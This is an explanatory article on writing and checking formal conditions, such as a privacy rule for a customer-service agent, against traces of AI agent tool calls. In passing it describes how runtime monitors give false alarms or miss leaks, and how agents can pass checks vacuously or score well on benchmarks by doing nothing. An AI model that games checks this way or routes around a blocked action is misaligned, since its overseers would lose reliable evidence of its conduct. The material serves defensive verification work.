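# Formal Safety Conditions for Machine Behaviour: How They Are Stated and Checked

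## What a formal condition on machine behaviour is

A formal condition on machine behaviour is a logical formula about what a machine does. The formula is either true or false for each run of the machine, and a program can often work out which. Computer scientists have written such formulas for ordinary software since the 1960s, and have more recently begun to write them for AI agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a database lookup or an e-mail program. The formula is meant to express a mandate, a rule for the machine's behaviour that people first state in ordinary language.

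Suppose a company has an agent answer its customers, and gives it this mandate: if it has read a customer's record, nothing it sends out may reveal that record without the customer's consent. As a condition, this becomes

∀m ∀c (Access(c) ∧ Output(m) → Comply(m,c))

Access, Output and Comply are predicates, which are statements with blanks that become true or false once someone fills them in. Access(c) means that the agent has read customer c's record, so Access(Ann) is true if it has read Ann's. Output(m) means that the agent sends message m outside the company. Comply(m,c) means that m contains no field of c's record or that c has consented. The quantifier ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula therefore means that, for every message m and every customer c, if the agent has read c's record and sends m outside the company, then m contains no field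 of c's record or c has consented.

Comply is itself shorthand. Written out, with ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and a second quantifier, ∃, for "there is", Comply(m,c) stands for

¬∃f (Field(f,c) ∧ Contains(m,f)) ∨ Consent(c)

Most of the difficulty is in the predicate Contains. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), which tests whether agents pass private facts to tools that don't need them, uses nearly the same predicate. Its value is 1 if a private item appears in the text the agent sends to a tool, and 0 otherwise. But an item can appear as an exact value, an alias, a paraphrase or a description in plain words. A text search finds exact values, but it would miss Ann's address if the agent wrote "the flat above the bakery".

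Logicians call the arrow the material conditional. The part before it is the antecedent, the part after it the consequent, and its meaning is nothing more than this table:

| Antecedent: Access(c) ∧ Output(m) | Consequent: Comply(m,c) | Whole implication |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The implication is false in only one row of the truth table, so a violation consists of a message m and a customer c for which Access(c) and Output(m) are true and Comply(m,c) is false. A checking program needs to find only one such pair to show that the condition is violated.

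The table differs from everyday "if" in two ways that matter here. An agent that never opens a record satisfies the condition whatever it sends, because the antecedent is never true (vacuous satisfaction). The arrow also requires no causal connection between its two sides. If the agent has read Ann's record and then copies her phone number from a public directory into a message, the second row still applies.

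### Evaluating the condition on a trace

A formula is true or false of a particular run of a system. The run is usually represented as a trace, the recorded sequence of the system's events. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system for planning and policing an agent's tool calls, the trace lists each tool the agent invokes, with its arguments and result. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) adds user and assistant messages but leaves out the model's internal reasoning, which its monitors neither observe nor constrain.

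Here is a trace of four events:

1. The agent reads Ann's record.
2. It sends a courier message m₁: "One parcel is ready for collection."
3. It sends the courier message m₂, which contains Ann's phone number.
4. The run ends.

Ann has not consented to anything. Say the company has one other customer, Ben, whose details appear in neither message. Two messages and two customers give four pairs to check:

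| Pair | Access(c) | Output(m) | Comply(m,c) | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁, Ann | true | true | true | true |
| m₂, Ann | true | true | false | **false** |
| m₁, Ben | false | true | true | true |
| m₂, Ben | false | true | true | true |

"For every" means that all four rows must be true. One is false, so the condition is false on this trace. The condition still held after event 2, but event 3 violated it, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change that.

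However, the formula does not account for the order of events. If the agent read Ann's record at the end of the run, after sending both messages, evaluating the finished trace would produce the same table, even though the agent could not have leaked a record it had not yet opened. Temporal logic operators such as "at some earlier point" fix this.

Conditions in current research have the same build. One airline policy that He and colleagues formalise lets an agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not already flown any part of it. In the style of the running example:

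∀x (Cancel(x) → ∃y (FlownCheck(y) ∧ Before(y,x) ∧ SameReservation(x,y) ∧ NoneFlown(y)))

Every cancellation must follow a check on the same reservation that returned a clean result. Another rule requires a refund to depend on an earlier lookup, which the arrow alone does not express. It uses a special predicate that is true only if the amount refunded derives from the data that an earlier reservation lookup returned.

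Kekatos and colleagues check recorded runs against the more general rule that every destructive action needs an earlier approval. In one run, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, asks for confirmation of a deletion and then deletes. The rule holds because the approval comes before the deletion. In another run, the agent exports data with no approval in the log, which violates the corresponding rule for exports.

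Their larger result is that a check can mislead when the trace omits events that the rule depends on. They ran five rules of this kind over recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. On runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of the runs with no attack. The recordings contain no approvals, so the consequent of each rule could never be true and every risky-looking action counted as a violation. The rules therefore did no better than a list of forbidden keywords would have. Similarly, if Ann consents by telephone and nobody logs it, the evaluation of the customer-service agent will report a leak that did not happen.

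### Specification, verification and enforcement

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, separates three problems that the claim that an agent is "formally safe" can conflate: whether the formula expresses what people meant, whether the system satisfies the formula, and what happens when the system does not.

Specification is the problem of finding a formula that means the same thing as the mandate. The condition in the running example does not quite do this. If Ann asks which phone number the company has on file and the agent replies with the number, the reply leaves the company and contains a field of her record. The condition is therefore false unless Ann's question counts as consent, though surely nobody who wrote the mandate wanted to forbid such an answer. Testing the agent against the formula would not expose this mistake, because the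 test takes the formula as correct.

Broader requirements are harder to formalise. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider the requirement that an AI system never do anything that might plausibly cause a human to be harmed. Stating this as a formula requires formal definitions of harm and causation, which they acknowledge are not easy to produce in general. A rule about the fields of a database record is among the easier conditions to formalise.

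Verification means finding out whether the system satisfies the formula. Dantas and colleagues write this as π ⊨ φ, "plan π satisfies property φ", and a checker can test it before, while or after the agent acts. The table above covers only one run. Even a table with no violations would be rather weak evidence about an agent that may answer the same request differently tomorrow. In the classical definition, from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a security policy is a predicate on sets of executions, and a system satisfies the policy if the predicate is true of the set of all its executions. For the customer-service agent, that set contains every run it could produce, including the ones nobody has seen.

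Enforcement means deciding what to do about a violation. A program that sits between the agent and the mail server can block m₂. But then the courier has no number to call, Ann's parcel may not arrive, and the agent may look for another way to pass the number on. He et al. observe that blocking an unsafe action can leave an agent stranded, with no principled way to recover. They therefore have the agent write a plan, which a verifier checks before the first tool call. If a monitor later blocks a step, the agent can consult the plan for another way to reach the same goal.

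### Formulas, prompts and constitutions

Instead of writing a formula, the company could have put its mandate in the agent's prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The model would then interpret the words afresh in every conversation. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends turning requirements into symbolic specifications because a model may interpret a requirement probabilistically, and nobody can verify a requirement in that form. In its example, an agent has access to a calendar and e-mail, and a conservative policy blocks the e-mail tool once the agent has listed the calendar's events, so that no private details get into a message. This crude rule means the same thing every time, though it will stop many harmless e-mails.

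A constitution is applied earlier, during training. Anthropic published a new one for its Claude models in January 2026, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company uses it to create synthetic training data. Dantas and colleagues class constitutions as soft constraints because they shape what a model tends to do but do not define a test that an action passes or fails. Anthropic chose this approach because it wants its models to apply broad principles in situations that a list of rules would not foresee, though it acknowledges that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". It still uses rules, which it calls hard constraints, for a few high-stakes behaviours.

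The running example shows an advantage of both judgement and formal conditions. When Ann asks for the number on file, a model with good judgement answers, but the formula counts the answer as a violation. When the agent sends that number to a courier, anyone with the trace and the definitions can establish the violation without relying on the model's account of its actions, and any two people who apply the definitions correctly will agree.

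That agreement depends on the definitions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a personal assistant split into several agents, one for each of its owner's relationships. When another agent asks about the owner's availability, the reply must not reveal why the owner is unavailable. The policy is a set of logical rules, but the rules use a language model to judge whether a reply reveals the reason. The logic joining the predicates is exact, but the verdict is only as reliable as the model that evaluates one of them.

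### Origins, and the return of interest

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, says program logics began with three papers: Alan Turing's in 1949, Robert Floyd's in 1967, and Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* in 1969. Hoare's notation P{Q}R means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. Hoare added that such methods can prove that a program does what its user intends, provided that someone can describe those intentions rigorously, and this proviso still applies.

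The vocabulary of access comes from computer security. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes a matrix with a row for each context in which a program can run and a column for each object, such as a file. The system refuses a program's attempt to read a file if the word "read" is missing from the corresponding cell. The Bell–LaPadula model, developed in the 1970s for the US Department of Defense, also restricts what a program may do with what it has read: if it can read one file and alter another, the second must be at least as secret as the first. This rule is already an implication from access to output. Schneider came closer to the running condition with a two-state automaton for the policy that no Send may follow a FileRead. That policy is stricter than the running condition, since it would also stop the harmless m₁.

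The idea of judging a whole run comes from *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), which treats an execution as a sequence of states and a specification as a claim about how predicates on those states develop over time. One of Pnueli's examples is freedom from division by zero, which requires the divisor to be nonzero whenever the program reaches a division. Pnueli remarked that the framework fits any system that evolves in discrete steps, including robots, so it also fits an agent making a sequence of tool calls.

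This tradition is hard to apply to a chatbot that only produces text. It is easier to apply to tool calls, because each call has a name, arguments and a result that predicates can refer to. Tool calls also carry more risk, since their effects can be hard or impossible to reverse. The harm may also come from a sequence of calls, which a check on one call at a time will miss. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a money transfer that may look ordinary until one asks how the agent got the payee's details. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, all from 2022 or later, and found that temporal logic was the most common formal method, used in 13 of them.

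Privacy rules like the one in the running example remain an open problem. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey from June, concludes that there is no way yet to state a privacy policy over an agent's whole workflow and guarantee that it is enforced. In November, He and colleagues reported no violations on 207 tasks with four models, where earlier defences had reached at most 93% conformance. But their specifications cover only the rules that a monitor can enforce over a record of tool calls. Such a monitor can check whether a message to a courier gives Ann away in a paraphrase only if someone supplies a predicate that can recognise the paraphrase.

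## Choosing the predicates and writing the implication

Before a program can evaluate the running condition on a real log, someone has to define Access, Output and Comply precisely enough for the program to decide whether each holds at any event. These definitions determine which leaks the check can detect.

### Access, output and compliance

Access(c) should be true once any field of c's record has entered the text that the model can draw on, whichever tool put it there. Requiring the log to contain a successful call to the tool that opens c's record would be too narrow. If the agent searches for customers in a particular street, the results may include Ann's phone number although the agent never opened her record. An agent with a memory may also have read the record last week, in a run with a different log. Under the broader definition, the program has to inspect the result of every call,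 but it can look for exact values because those results mostly come from the company's own database.

Output(m) is also hard to define. An e-mail to a courier is clearly an output, but so are a calendar invitation, the name of an uploaded file, and a web search for Ann's name and street, since the search engine's operator receives the query. Someone has to list the tools that send text outside the company and update the list whenever the agent gets a new tool.

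Comply(m,c) combines two questions. A database field can answer whether Ann has consented, provided that staff fill it in. Whether the message contains a field of her record is harder: because of paraphrases, a person or a model must read the message and decide. (For some predicates no program can decide every case.)

The effect of a mistake depends on which side of the arrow the predicate stands:

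| Predicate | If it is wrongly true | If it is wrongly false |
|---|---|---|
| Access(c) | possible false alarm | a leak may pass |
| Output(m) | possible false alarm | a leak may pass |
| Comply(m,c) | a leak may pass | possible false alarm |

A missing log entry for a read is therefore more serious than it looks. It makes the antecedent false, so the condition holds and no error message appears.

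Some predicates need only the log and the database. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four such checks on an airline's customer-service agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers and a written policy. Each check, which they call a gate, is a small function that takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject" without using a language model. One gate blocks a change to the number of passengers, and another blocks any write to a record the agent has not read in the current session, which is close to the predicate Access. The gates matter because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. For an agent running on GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error. With the gates, the share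 of successful trials rose from 29.6% to 42.0%.

But a predicate can read its data perfectly and still give wrong results. The gate for cancellations was right all 161 times it fired, whereas another of the four gates was right only 5% of the time. Both are deterministic functions of the same database, so the difference presumably lies in how well each matches the policy.

Other predicates need a judge. In *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), the judge is an agent that checks the actions of another agent, which operates websites. It reads "action predicates" such as delete_data off the other agent's output. For "state predicates" such as is_private, it searches the history of the run, queries a small fine-tuned model for a yes-or-no answer, or calls a content-moderation service. Because a predicate can end up with the wrong value, Chen and colleagues add rules that relate predicates to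 each other, such as "if a dataset is private, it belongs to the class GitLab calls red data", so that one value can correct another. They also give each rule a learned weight, because treating rules as absolute led to too many false alarms. The weights help with noisy predicates, but they also mean that a violated rule no longer settles the verdict by itself.

### The arithmetic of detector errors

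Suppose the agent sends 10,000 messages, of which 200 violate the condition. A detector misses 5% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted messages.

| | Blocked | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating messages | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Permitted messages | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| All messages | 386 | 9,614 | 10,000 |

Ten leaks get through. Of the 386 blocked messages, 196 were permitted, so about half of the blocks are wrong, even though the detector classifies about 98% of messages correctly. This happens because permitted messages outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so 2% of permitted messages is about as many as 95% of violations. For only a tenth of the blocks to be wrong, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 21 permitted messages, or 0.2% of them.

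This problem is often hard to see in benchmark results. Chen and colleagues report that their guard finds 90.1% of the violated rules and wrongly flags 4.8% of the safe runs, which is good on a benchmark that pairs every unsafe run with a safe one. If the same false-alarm rate applied to the company's messages, the guard would block about 470 permitted ones. Even if it also caught all 200 violations, 70% of its blocks would be wrong.

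An exact antecedent can reduce the number of wrongly blocked messages. A message violates the running condition only if the agent has read a record. Suppose a program can check this from the log and finds that it is true for only 1,000 of the 10,000 messages. All 200 violations are among them, so the detector doesn't have to check the other 9,000. It now wrongly flags 2% of the 800 messages that don't violate the condition, so only 16 of its 206 blocks are wrong. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, since a message written after reading a customer's record is more likely to look like a leak. Still, it is usually worth putting as much of a condition as possible into predicates that a program can check from the log, which leaves the judge a narrower question.

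### Axioms that contain their conclusion

A predicate can also go wrong because someone has built the desired result into it. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, which they revised in March 2026, set out axioms and theorems about fair and explainable AI systems. One axiom concerns systems that learn iteratively. With L(x) for "x learns iteratively", B for "exhibits bias" and ◇ for "eventually", it is

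L(x) → ◇¬B(x)_train ∧ ◇¬B(x)_deploy

That is, a system that learns iteratively will at some time be free of bias in training and at some time be free of bias in deployment. A later theorem states that if a system is biased in training but learns iteratively, its bias in deployment will eventually disappear:

B(x)_train ∧ L(x) → ◇¬B(x)_deploy

The proof takes L(x) from the theorem's antecedent, applies the axiom and keeps the second half of the result. It never uses the assumption that the system was biased in training. The theorem is valid, but it adds no information to the axiom.

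The definition of L(x) does not support the axiom either. Priya and Rao define iterative learning as any process that updates a model's parameters from new data at each step. A lender that retrains its model every month on its own past decisions meets this definition, and nothing in the definition prevents the model from learning the bias in those decisions each time it is retrained.

Priya and Rao defend these descriptive axioms as characterising an "idealized compliant system", one that meets its obligations by definition, much as multi-agent research often assumes that agents comply with the norms. That is a fair reading of an axiom such as "if a system is ethical, the actions it performs are ethical". The defence is weaker for the axiom about learning, whose antecedent requires only that the system learns, not that it is ethical or compliant. Priya and Rao also write that removing bias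 in practice requires techniques such as rebalancing the data or adding fairness constraints to the training. A predicate for "learns iteratively with techniques that remove bias" would have made the axiom more plausible, though someone would then have to show that the techniques work.

Combining axioms can make such assumptions harder to notice. One of the axioms is that any system with retrofitted explainability (an outside algorithm that explains its decisions) is ethical. Another is that an ethical system is always fair. Together, they imply that a system with an explanation tool attached is always fair, which is almost certainly unintended.

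### The COMPAS and loan tests

Priya and Rao then test two systems: COMPAS, which scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and a system that approves or rejects loans. They write five properties for each and give them to Z3, an SMT solver, along with a public dataset of people and decisions. The solver does not see the models themselves. Columns in the dataset decide the predicates:

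| Predicate | What makes it true of a person |
|---|---|
| The system considers the person's sensitive attributes | the person is African-American (COMPAS) or female (loans) |
| The system assesses the person's risk of reoffending | the dataset records that the person reoffended |
| The system labels the person a recidivist | the person's risk score is at least 5 out of 10 |
| The person may appeal | the risk category is "High" (COMPAS), or the system rejected the loan (loans) |

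COMPAS satisfied two of its properties and failed three, which concerned assessing people without using sensitive attributes, labelling people because of such attributes, and labelling people with no prior offences. The loan system satisfied three but failed the property that similar applicants get the same decision and the one that forbids decisions based on sensitive attributes. Priya and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical, but add that the results illustrate the method and are not claims about deployed systems.

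The table shows why the results mean little. "Considers sensitive attributes" should describe what the system does, but the column used for it records whether the person is African-American. The first property that COMPAS failed is the implication "if the system does not consider the person's sensitive attributes, it assesses the person". After the substitution, it becomes "everyone who is not African-American reoffended". One white defendant who did not reoffend makes that false, however COMPAS treats race. Testing whether a system uses race requires changing the race in an otherwise identical case and seeing whether the decision changes, which a single row of a dataset cannot show.

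Some of the passes are just as uninformative. One loan property requires the system to decide on every application, but its formula is "approved or not approved", which is true of every application, including one that nobody opened. Another requires that rejected applicants be able to appeal, but the dataset has no column for appeals, so the predicate "may appeal" is true exactly when the loan was rejected. The property would hold even if the lender had no appeals procedure.

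The failed loan property about similar applicants is more sensible. It requires the same decision for any two people whose credit scores and incomes differ by no more than a set margin. But any lender with a cut-off will violate it when two applicants fall just on either side of that cut-off. Priya and Rao take the failure as evidence of a disparity between men and women, although gender does not appear in the formula.

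The remaining three formulas fail because of how they use the arrow. For the loan system, the mandate "it is forbidden to base decisions on sensitive attributes" becomes a ban on the implication "sensitive → approved", which amounts to requiring the one case where the implication is false, "sensitive and not approved". Since the formula covers every applicant, and "sensitive" here means female, it requires every applicant to be a woman whom the system rejects. The two COMPAS formulas have the same flaw. One requires every defendant to have no prior offences and no recidivist label, when the mandate was only that defendants without prior offences should not get the label (¬Prior → ¬Labelled). Almost any dataset would fail such a test.

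### "If", "only if" and "unless"

A common mistake is to reverse the implication. "The agent may send Ann's number only if she has consented" makes consent necessary for sending, and is written Send → Consent. "If Ann has consented, the agent sends her number" makes consent sufficient for sending, and is written Consent → Send. The first formula forbids sending without consent. Using the second instead would allow that, and the agent would violate the rule if Ann consented and it never sent her number to anyone.

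Chen and colleagues have GPT-4o translate policy documents into logical rules, and their prompt for this task contains exactly this mistake. As a model of good translation, it renders "only authorized users can access personal data" as

(is_authorized ∧ has_legitimate_need) ⇒ access_personal_data

The English sentence does not mention a legitimate need, but the addition is harmless compared with the direction of the arrow. The truth table compares the formula with its reverse:

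| Authorised and in need | Accesses the data | Prompt's formula: authorised → access | Reverse: access → authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** | true |
| false | true | true | **false** |
| false | false | true | true |

In the third row, someone without authorisation reads personal data. The sentence is meant to forbid this, but the prompt's formula is true in that row. The formula is false only in the second row, where an authorised person with a legitimate need does not read the data.

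Reading "can access" as "has permission to access" does not fix the formula. Authorisation then implies permission, which translates "all authorised users can access personal data" but leaves out what "only" adds, that nobody else can.

Elsewhere in the paper, the direction is correct. One rule, taken from GitLab's handbook, is that if data are confidential and the user is not authorised, the user does not delete them. A simpler example is ¬is_user_authorized → ¬delete_data. This is equivalent to delete_data → is_user_authorized, because reversing an implication and negating both sides (contraposition) never changes its truth value. Reversing it without the negations turns a necessary condition into a sufficient one. In a later step, GPT-4o revises inaccurate rules, and human experts may correct the result. The finished rules may therefore be correct, even though the prompt gave the translating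 model a wrong example each time. A simple precaution is to write down, for every rule, one case it must forbid and one it must allow, and to evaluate the formula on both.

"Unless" usually means "if not". "The message must not contain Ann's number unless she has consented" becomes ¬Consent → ¬Contains or, by contraposition, Contains → Consent. If she has consented, the message may contain the number or omit it, which is what the company wants. But people sometimes use "unless" in a stronger sense. From "complaints go to a manager unless the agent has resolved them", many readers would infer that resolved complaints should not go to a manager. The plain translation, ¬Resolved → Manager, does not include that rule. If the company wants it, someone has to add Resolved → ¬Manager.

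### Quantifiers

Moving a quantifier by a few characters can disable a condition. The running condition begins ∀m ∀c, so it applies to each customer separately. Suppose someone writes this instead:

∀m ((∀c Access(c)) ∧ Output(m) → ∀c Comply(m,c))

The antecedent now requires the agent to have read every customer's record. With 50,000 customers, the agent could read 49,999 records and publish them all without violating the formula.

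The order of ∀ and ∃ also matters. "A supervisor must approve every message" can mean that each message needs some supervisor's approval (∀m ∃s Approve(s,m)), or that one particular supervisor must approve them all (∃s ∀m Approve(s,m)). If the company means the first and a programmer writes the second, the condition will fail when that supervisor is on holiday and another approves the messages instead.

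A predicate may also have too few blanks. Consent(c) has a blank for the customer but none for the message, the recipient or the purpose. Once Ann agrees that a courier may have her phone number, Consent(Ann) is true, and the condition no longer restricts what the agent sends to anyone about her. Consent(c,f,r), "c has agreed that recipient r may receive field f", is closer to what people mean by consent, but it makes the check longer and requires better records. The company may also want to sort the fields into classes, so that a medical note gets more protection than a postcode.

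### Exceptions and defaults

When Ann asks which number the company has on file and the agent tells her, the running condition counts the answer as a leak. An exception repairs this. Let ToSubject(m,c) mean that every recipient of m is c. Then the condition becomes

∀m ∀c (Access(c) ∧ Output(m) ∧ ¬ToSubject(m,c) → Comply(m,c))

If the definition required only that some recipient of m is c, rather than every recipient, the agent could send Ann's details to a courier as long as it copied her in.

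The exception could also go on the other side of the arrow, as Comply(m,c) ∨ ToSubject(m,c), since the two formulas have the same truth table. In a program, though, they may behave differently when a value is missing. Suppose the agent sends a message to an address that the database does not link to anyone. A program that applies the rule only after establishing that the recipient is not Ann lets the message through, while one that applies the rule unless the recipient is shown to be Ann checks the content. The programmer has to choose between these behaviours because the truth table has no row for "unknown".

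The same choice arises for a whole set of rules. Reddy and colleagues allow every call that no gate rejects. If a gate crashes, the call also goes through, which they chose so that faulty gates would not cause new false blocks. A rule that nobody thought of is then a permission. Under default denial, the company instead lists what the agent may send and blocks the rest:

∀m (Output(m) → Template(m) ∨ Reply(m) ∨ Approved(m))

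Template(m) might mean that m is a standard text with no personal details, Reply(m) that it answers a customer about that customer's own record, and Approved(m) that a member of staff has approved it. Under default denial, a case nobody thought of leads to a wrongly blocked message instead of a leak. Customers will complain about wrongly blocked messages, but the company may never learn of a leak. This is a good reason to prefer default denial for messages that carry personal data, except where a delay would do more harm than a mistake.

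### Vacuous satisfaction

An agent may still easily satisfy a stricter condition without doing anything useful. An agent that sends no messages satisfies the running condition vacuously, as does the agent that never opens a record. A company that counted only violations would rate both as perfect.

Hardware and software engineers have met this problem in model checking. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant gave the first formal definition in 1994, under the name antecedent failure. A rule "whenever p, then q" has this flaw in a model where p can never be true. Later work by Beer and colleagues covered other formulas. As Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) summarise it, a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if that part does not affect whether the formula holds in the model. They recommend testing for vacuity every time a model checker runs.

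The standard test replaces a part of the formula with a constant, "true" or "false", chosen so that the whole becomes harder to satisfy. If the formula still holds, the part was doing nothing. For the running condition, replacing Comply(m,c) with "false" gives

∀m ∀c (Access(c) ∧ Output(m) → false)

The stricter condition holds only if the agent reads no records or sends no messages. If the agent reads Ann's record and sends only m₁, the harmless note to the courier, the run satisfies the original condition but not the stricter one, so the agent did not pass vacuously. *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* calls such a run an interesting witness and gives a general method for producing one. For a rule that every request gets a reply, an interesting witness is a run that satisfies the rule and contains a request.

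That paper also tests whether every part of a formula matters, which can be too strict. In the run with m₁, replacing Access(c) with "true" gives a formula requiring every message to comply, whether or not the agent has read anything. The run satisfies this formula, so by this test Access had no effect, even though nothing is wrong with the run. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* lists this as one weakness of the substitution test, because it makes the vacuity of too many formulas debatable. For a prohibition, the most important substitution is in the consequent, because it shows whether the agent ever had anything to comply with.

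The test also depends on what the predicates mean. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a vehicle requirement that joins "speed above 100" and "speed above 80" with "or". Any speed above 100 is also above 80, so the first predicate is redundant. A program that treats the two as unrelated letters, a and b, will not detect this. The paper also defines vacuity for a single recorded trace, so a company can run the test on its logs without a model of the agent.

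Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applies the test to behaviour a system has learned by trial and error. In one example, an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole, and if it steps on a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits both squares, and the other avoids "act". An ordinary evaluation gives them the same score. Replacing "reset" with "false" turns the rule into "never step on act", which only the second path still satisfies.

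Bacchiani turns this into a score, the share of successful runs in which the audited part of the formula made no difference to whether the formula was satisfied. If the customer-service agent satisfies its condition in 990 runs, and in 900 of them it never opened a record or never sent a message, the score for Comply is 0.91. Whether that is bad depends on the requests. If most customers only wanted to know the opening hours, the agent had no reason to open a record. Bacchiani therefore compares the score with the lowest score any policy could achieve in the same environment while satisfying the formula at least as often. A large gap means the agent could have done the job in ways that made the rule apply, but learned to avoid those ways.

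*Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that vacuity checks have long been routine in commercial model checkers, but that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks in the software around an AI agent, so the same mistake keeps recurring unnoticed.

### Pairing a prohibition with useful work

Detecting a vacuous pass does not prevent one. The usual remedy is to add a condition that the agent can satisfy only by doing its job. The formula in Bacchiani's grid example already includes one, since the agent must eventually reach the goal as well as avoid the holes. For the customer-service agent, it might be

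∀r (Request(r) → ∃m (Output(m) ∧ Answers(m,r)))

An agent that sends nothing now violates this condition as soon as a customer asks something. A full version of the condition would also need a deadline. He and colleagues build the same idea into their verifier, which rejects a plan that could get stuck halfway, even if the plan breaks no rule.

The pair works only if its new predicate is strict enough. If Answers(m,r) is true of any reply, the agent can satisfy it by sending "Thank you for your message" to everyone. Something similar happened with τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used. It scores an agent by the final state of the database and, for some tasks, by whether its answers contain a required text. When the correct response is to refuse a cancellation, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing leaves it in the correct state.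 *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stopped immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent scored 54% on the airline tasks when running on Claude Opus 4.1 and 30% when running on GPT-5, which is lower than the score for stopping immediately.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) tests each action in two versions of the same task, one risky and one harmless. The versions share the request and the available actions but differ in one fact, such as whether an approval exists. This catches an agent that always refuses, which never violates the policy in the risky version but fails the harmless one.

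How task completion and compliance are combined also matters. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) reports the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes without a violation. Chen and colleagues instead report the share of completed tasks in which the agent complied. On GitLab tasks, their guard raised this figure from 22.8% to 50.7%. However, the figure leaves out the tasks that the agent failed, so a guard could raise it by making the agent give up on the risky ones. An agent that completed two tasks out of a hundred, both without a violation, would get 100% by this measure and a safe success rate of 2%.

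*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, classifies every run as successful, safe but incomplete, or unsafe, and reports the share of each. The safe but incomplete runs can be of two kinds. In some, the agent could have finished safely but did not. In others, the conditions conflict. For example, if the courier cannot deliver without Ann's number and she has not consented to sharing it, no message satisfies both the prohibition and the duty to get her parcel delivered. The fault then lies with the pair of conditions, and the company has to decide which one takes priority.

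## Conditions about order, deadlines and leaks

The predicate Access(c) implicitly refers to time. The agent reads a record at one position in the trace and writes to the courier at a later one, so "has read" means that a read occurred at some earlier point. To express this, the condition needs an operator that means "at some earlier point" and a predicate Read(c), which is true only at the event where data from c's record enters the model's text.

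### Temporal operators on finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) evaluates a formula at one event of a trace, and its operators connect that event to earlier or later ones. LTL originally assumed runs that never end, which suits an operating system. An agent's run does end, so Dantas and colleagues define safety properties of agents with the finite-trace version, which De Giacomo and Vardi analysed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). These are the usual operators, with φ and ψ standing for any formulas:

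| Operator | Name | True at event i if |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | there is an event i+1, and φ is true there |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ is true at i or at some later event |
| □φ | always | φ is true at i and at every later event |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at i or later, and φ is true at every event from i until then |
| ●φ | previous | there is an event i−1, and φ is true there |
| ◆φ | once | φ is true at i or at some earlier event |
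| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at i or earlier, and φ is true at every event after that, up to and including i |

The end of the trace changes what some formulas mean. At the last event ○φ is false whatever φ is, so a run that ends with a tool call violates the rule "after every tool call, the next event is a check of its result". On an endless run □◇φ means that φ is true infinitely often, but on a finite run, De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that φ is true at the last event, and so does ◇□φ. An engineer who copies "the system always eventually returns to idle" from an operating systems textbook will therefore get a rule that the agent must be idle when the run ends.

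With these operators, the running condition becomes

□ ∀m ∀c (Output(m) ∧ ◆Read(c) → Comply(m,c))

That is, whenever the agent sends a message outside the company, the message must comply for every customer whose record the agent has read by then. Here is a trace in which Ann's phone number leaves the company twice, without her consent:

| Event | Read(Ann) | ◆Read(Ann) | Output(m) | Comply(m,Ann) | Implication |
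|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent repeats to a courier a number that the courier has just quoted | false | false | true | false | true |
| 2. It reads Ann's record | true | true | false | – | true |
| 3. It sends "One parcel is ready for collection" | false | true | true | true | true |
| 4. It sends a message with Ann's number | false | true | true | false | **false** |
| 5. The run ends | false | true | false | – | true |

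"Always" requires the last column to be true in every row. It is false for event 4, so the condition is false on this trace. If the plain implication were evaluated on the finished trace, event 1 would also be a violation, even though the agent had not yet opened the record.

Consent needs the same treatment. If Comply uses ◆Consent(c), Ann's consent lasts for ever, even if she withdraws it an hour later. The formula ¬Withdraw(c) S Consent(c) is better because it requires that she has consented and has not withdrawn it since.

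The operator ◆ covers only past events in the current trace, so it misses a record that the agent read in an earlier run and still has in memory. To include such records, the company would have to join the logs or start each log with a list of the records still in memory.

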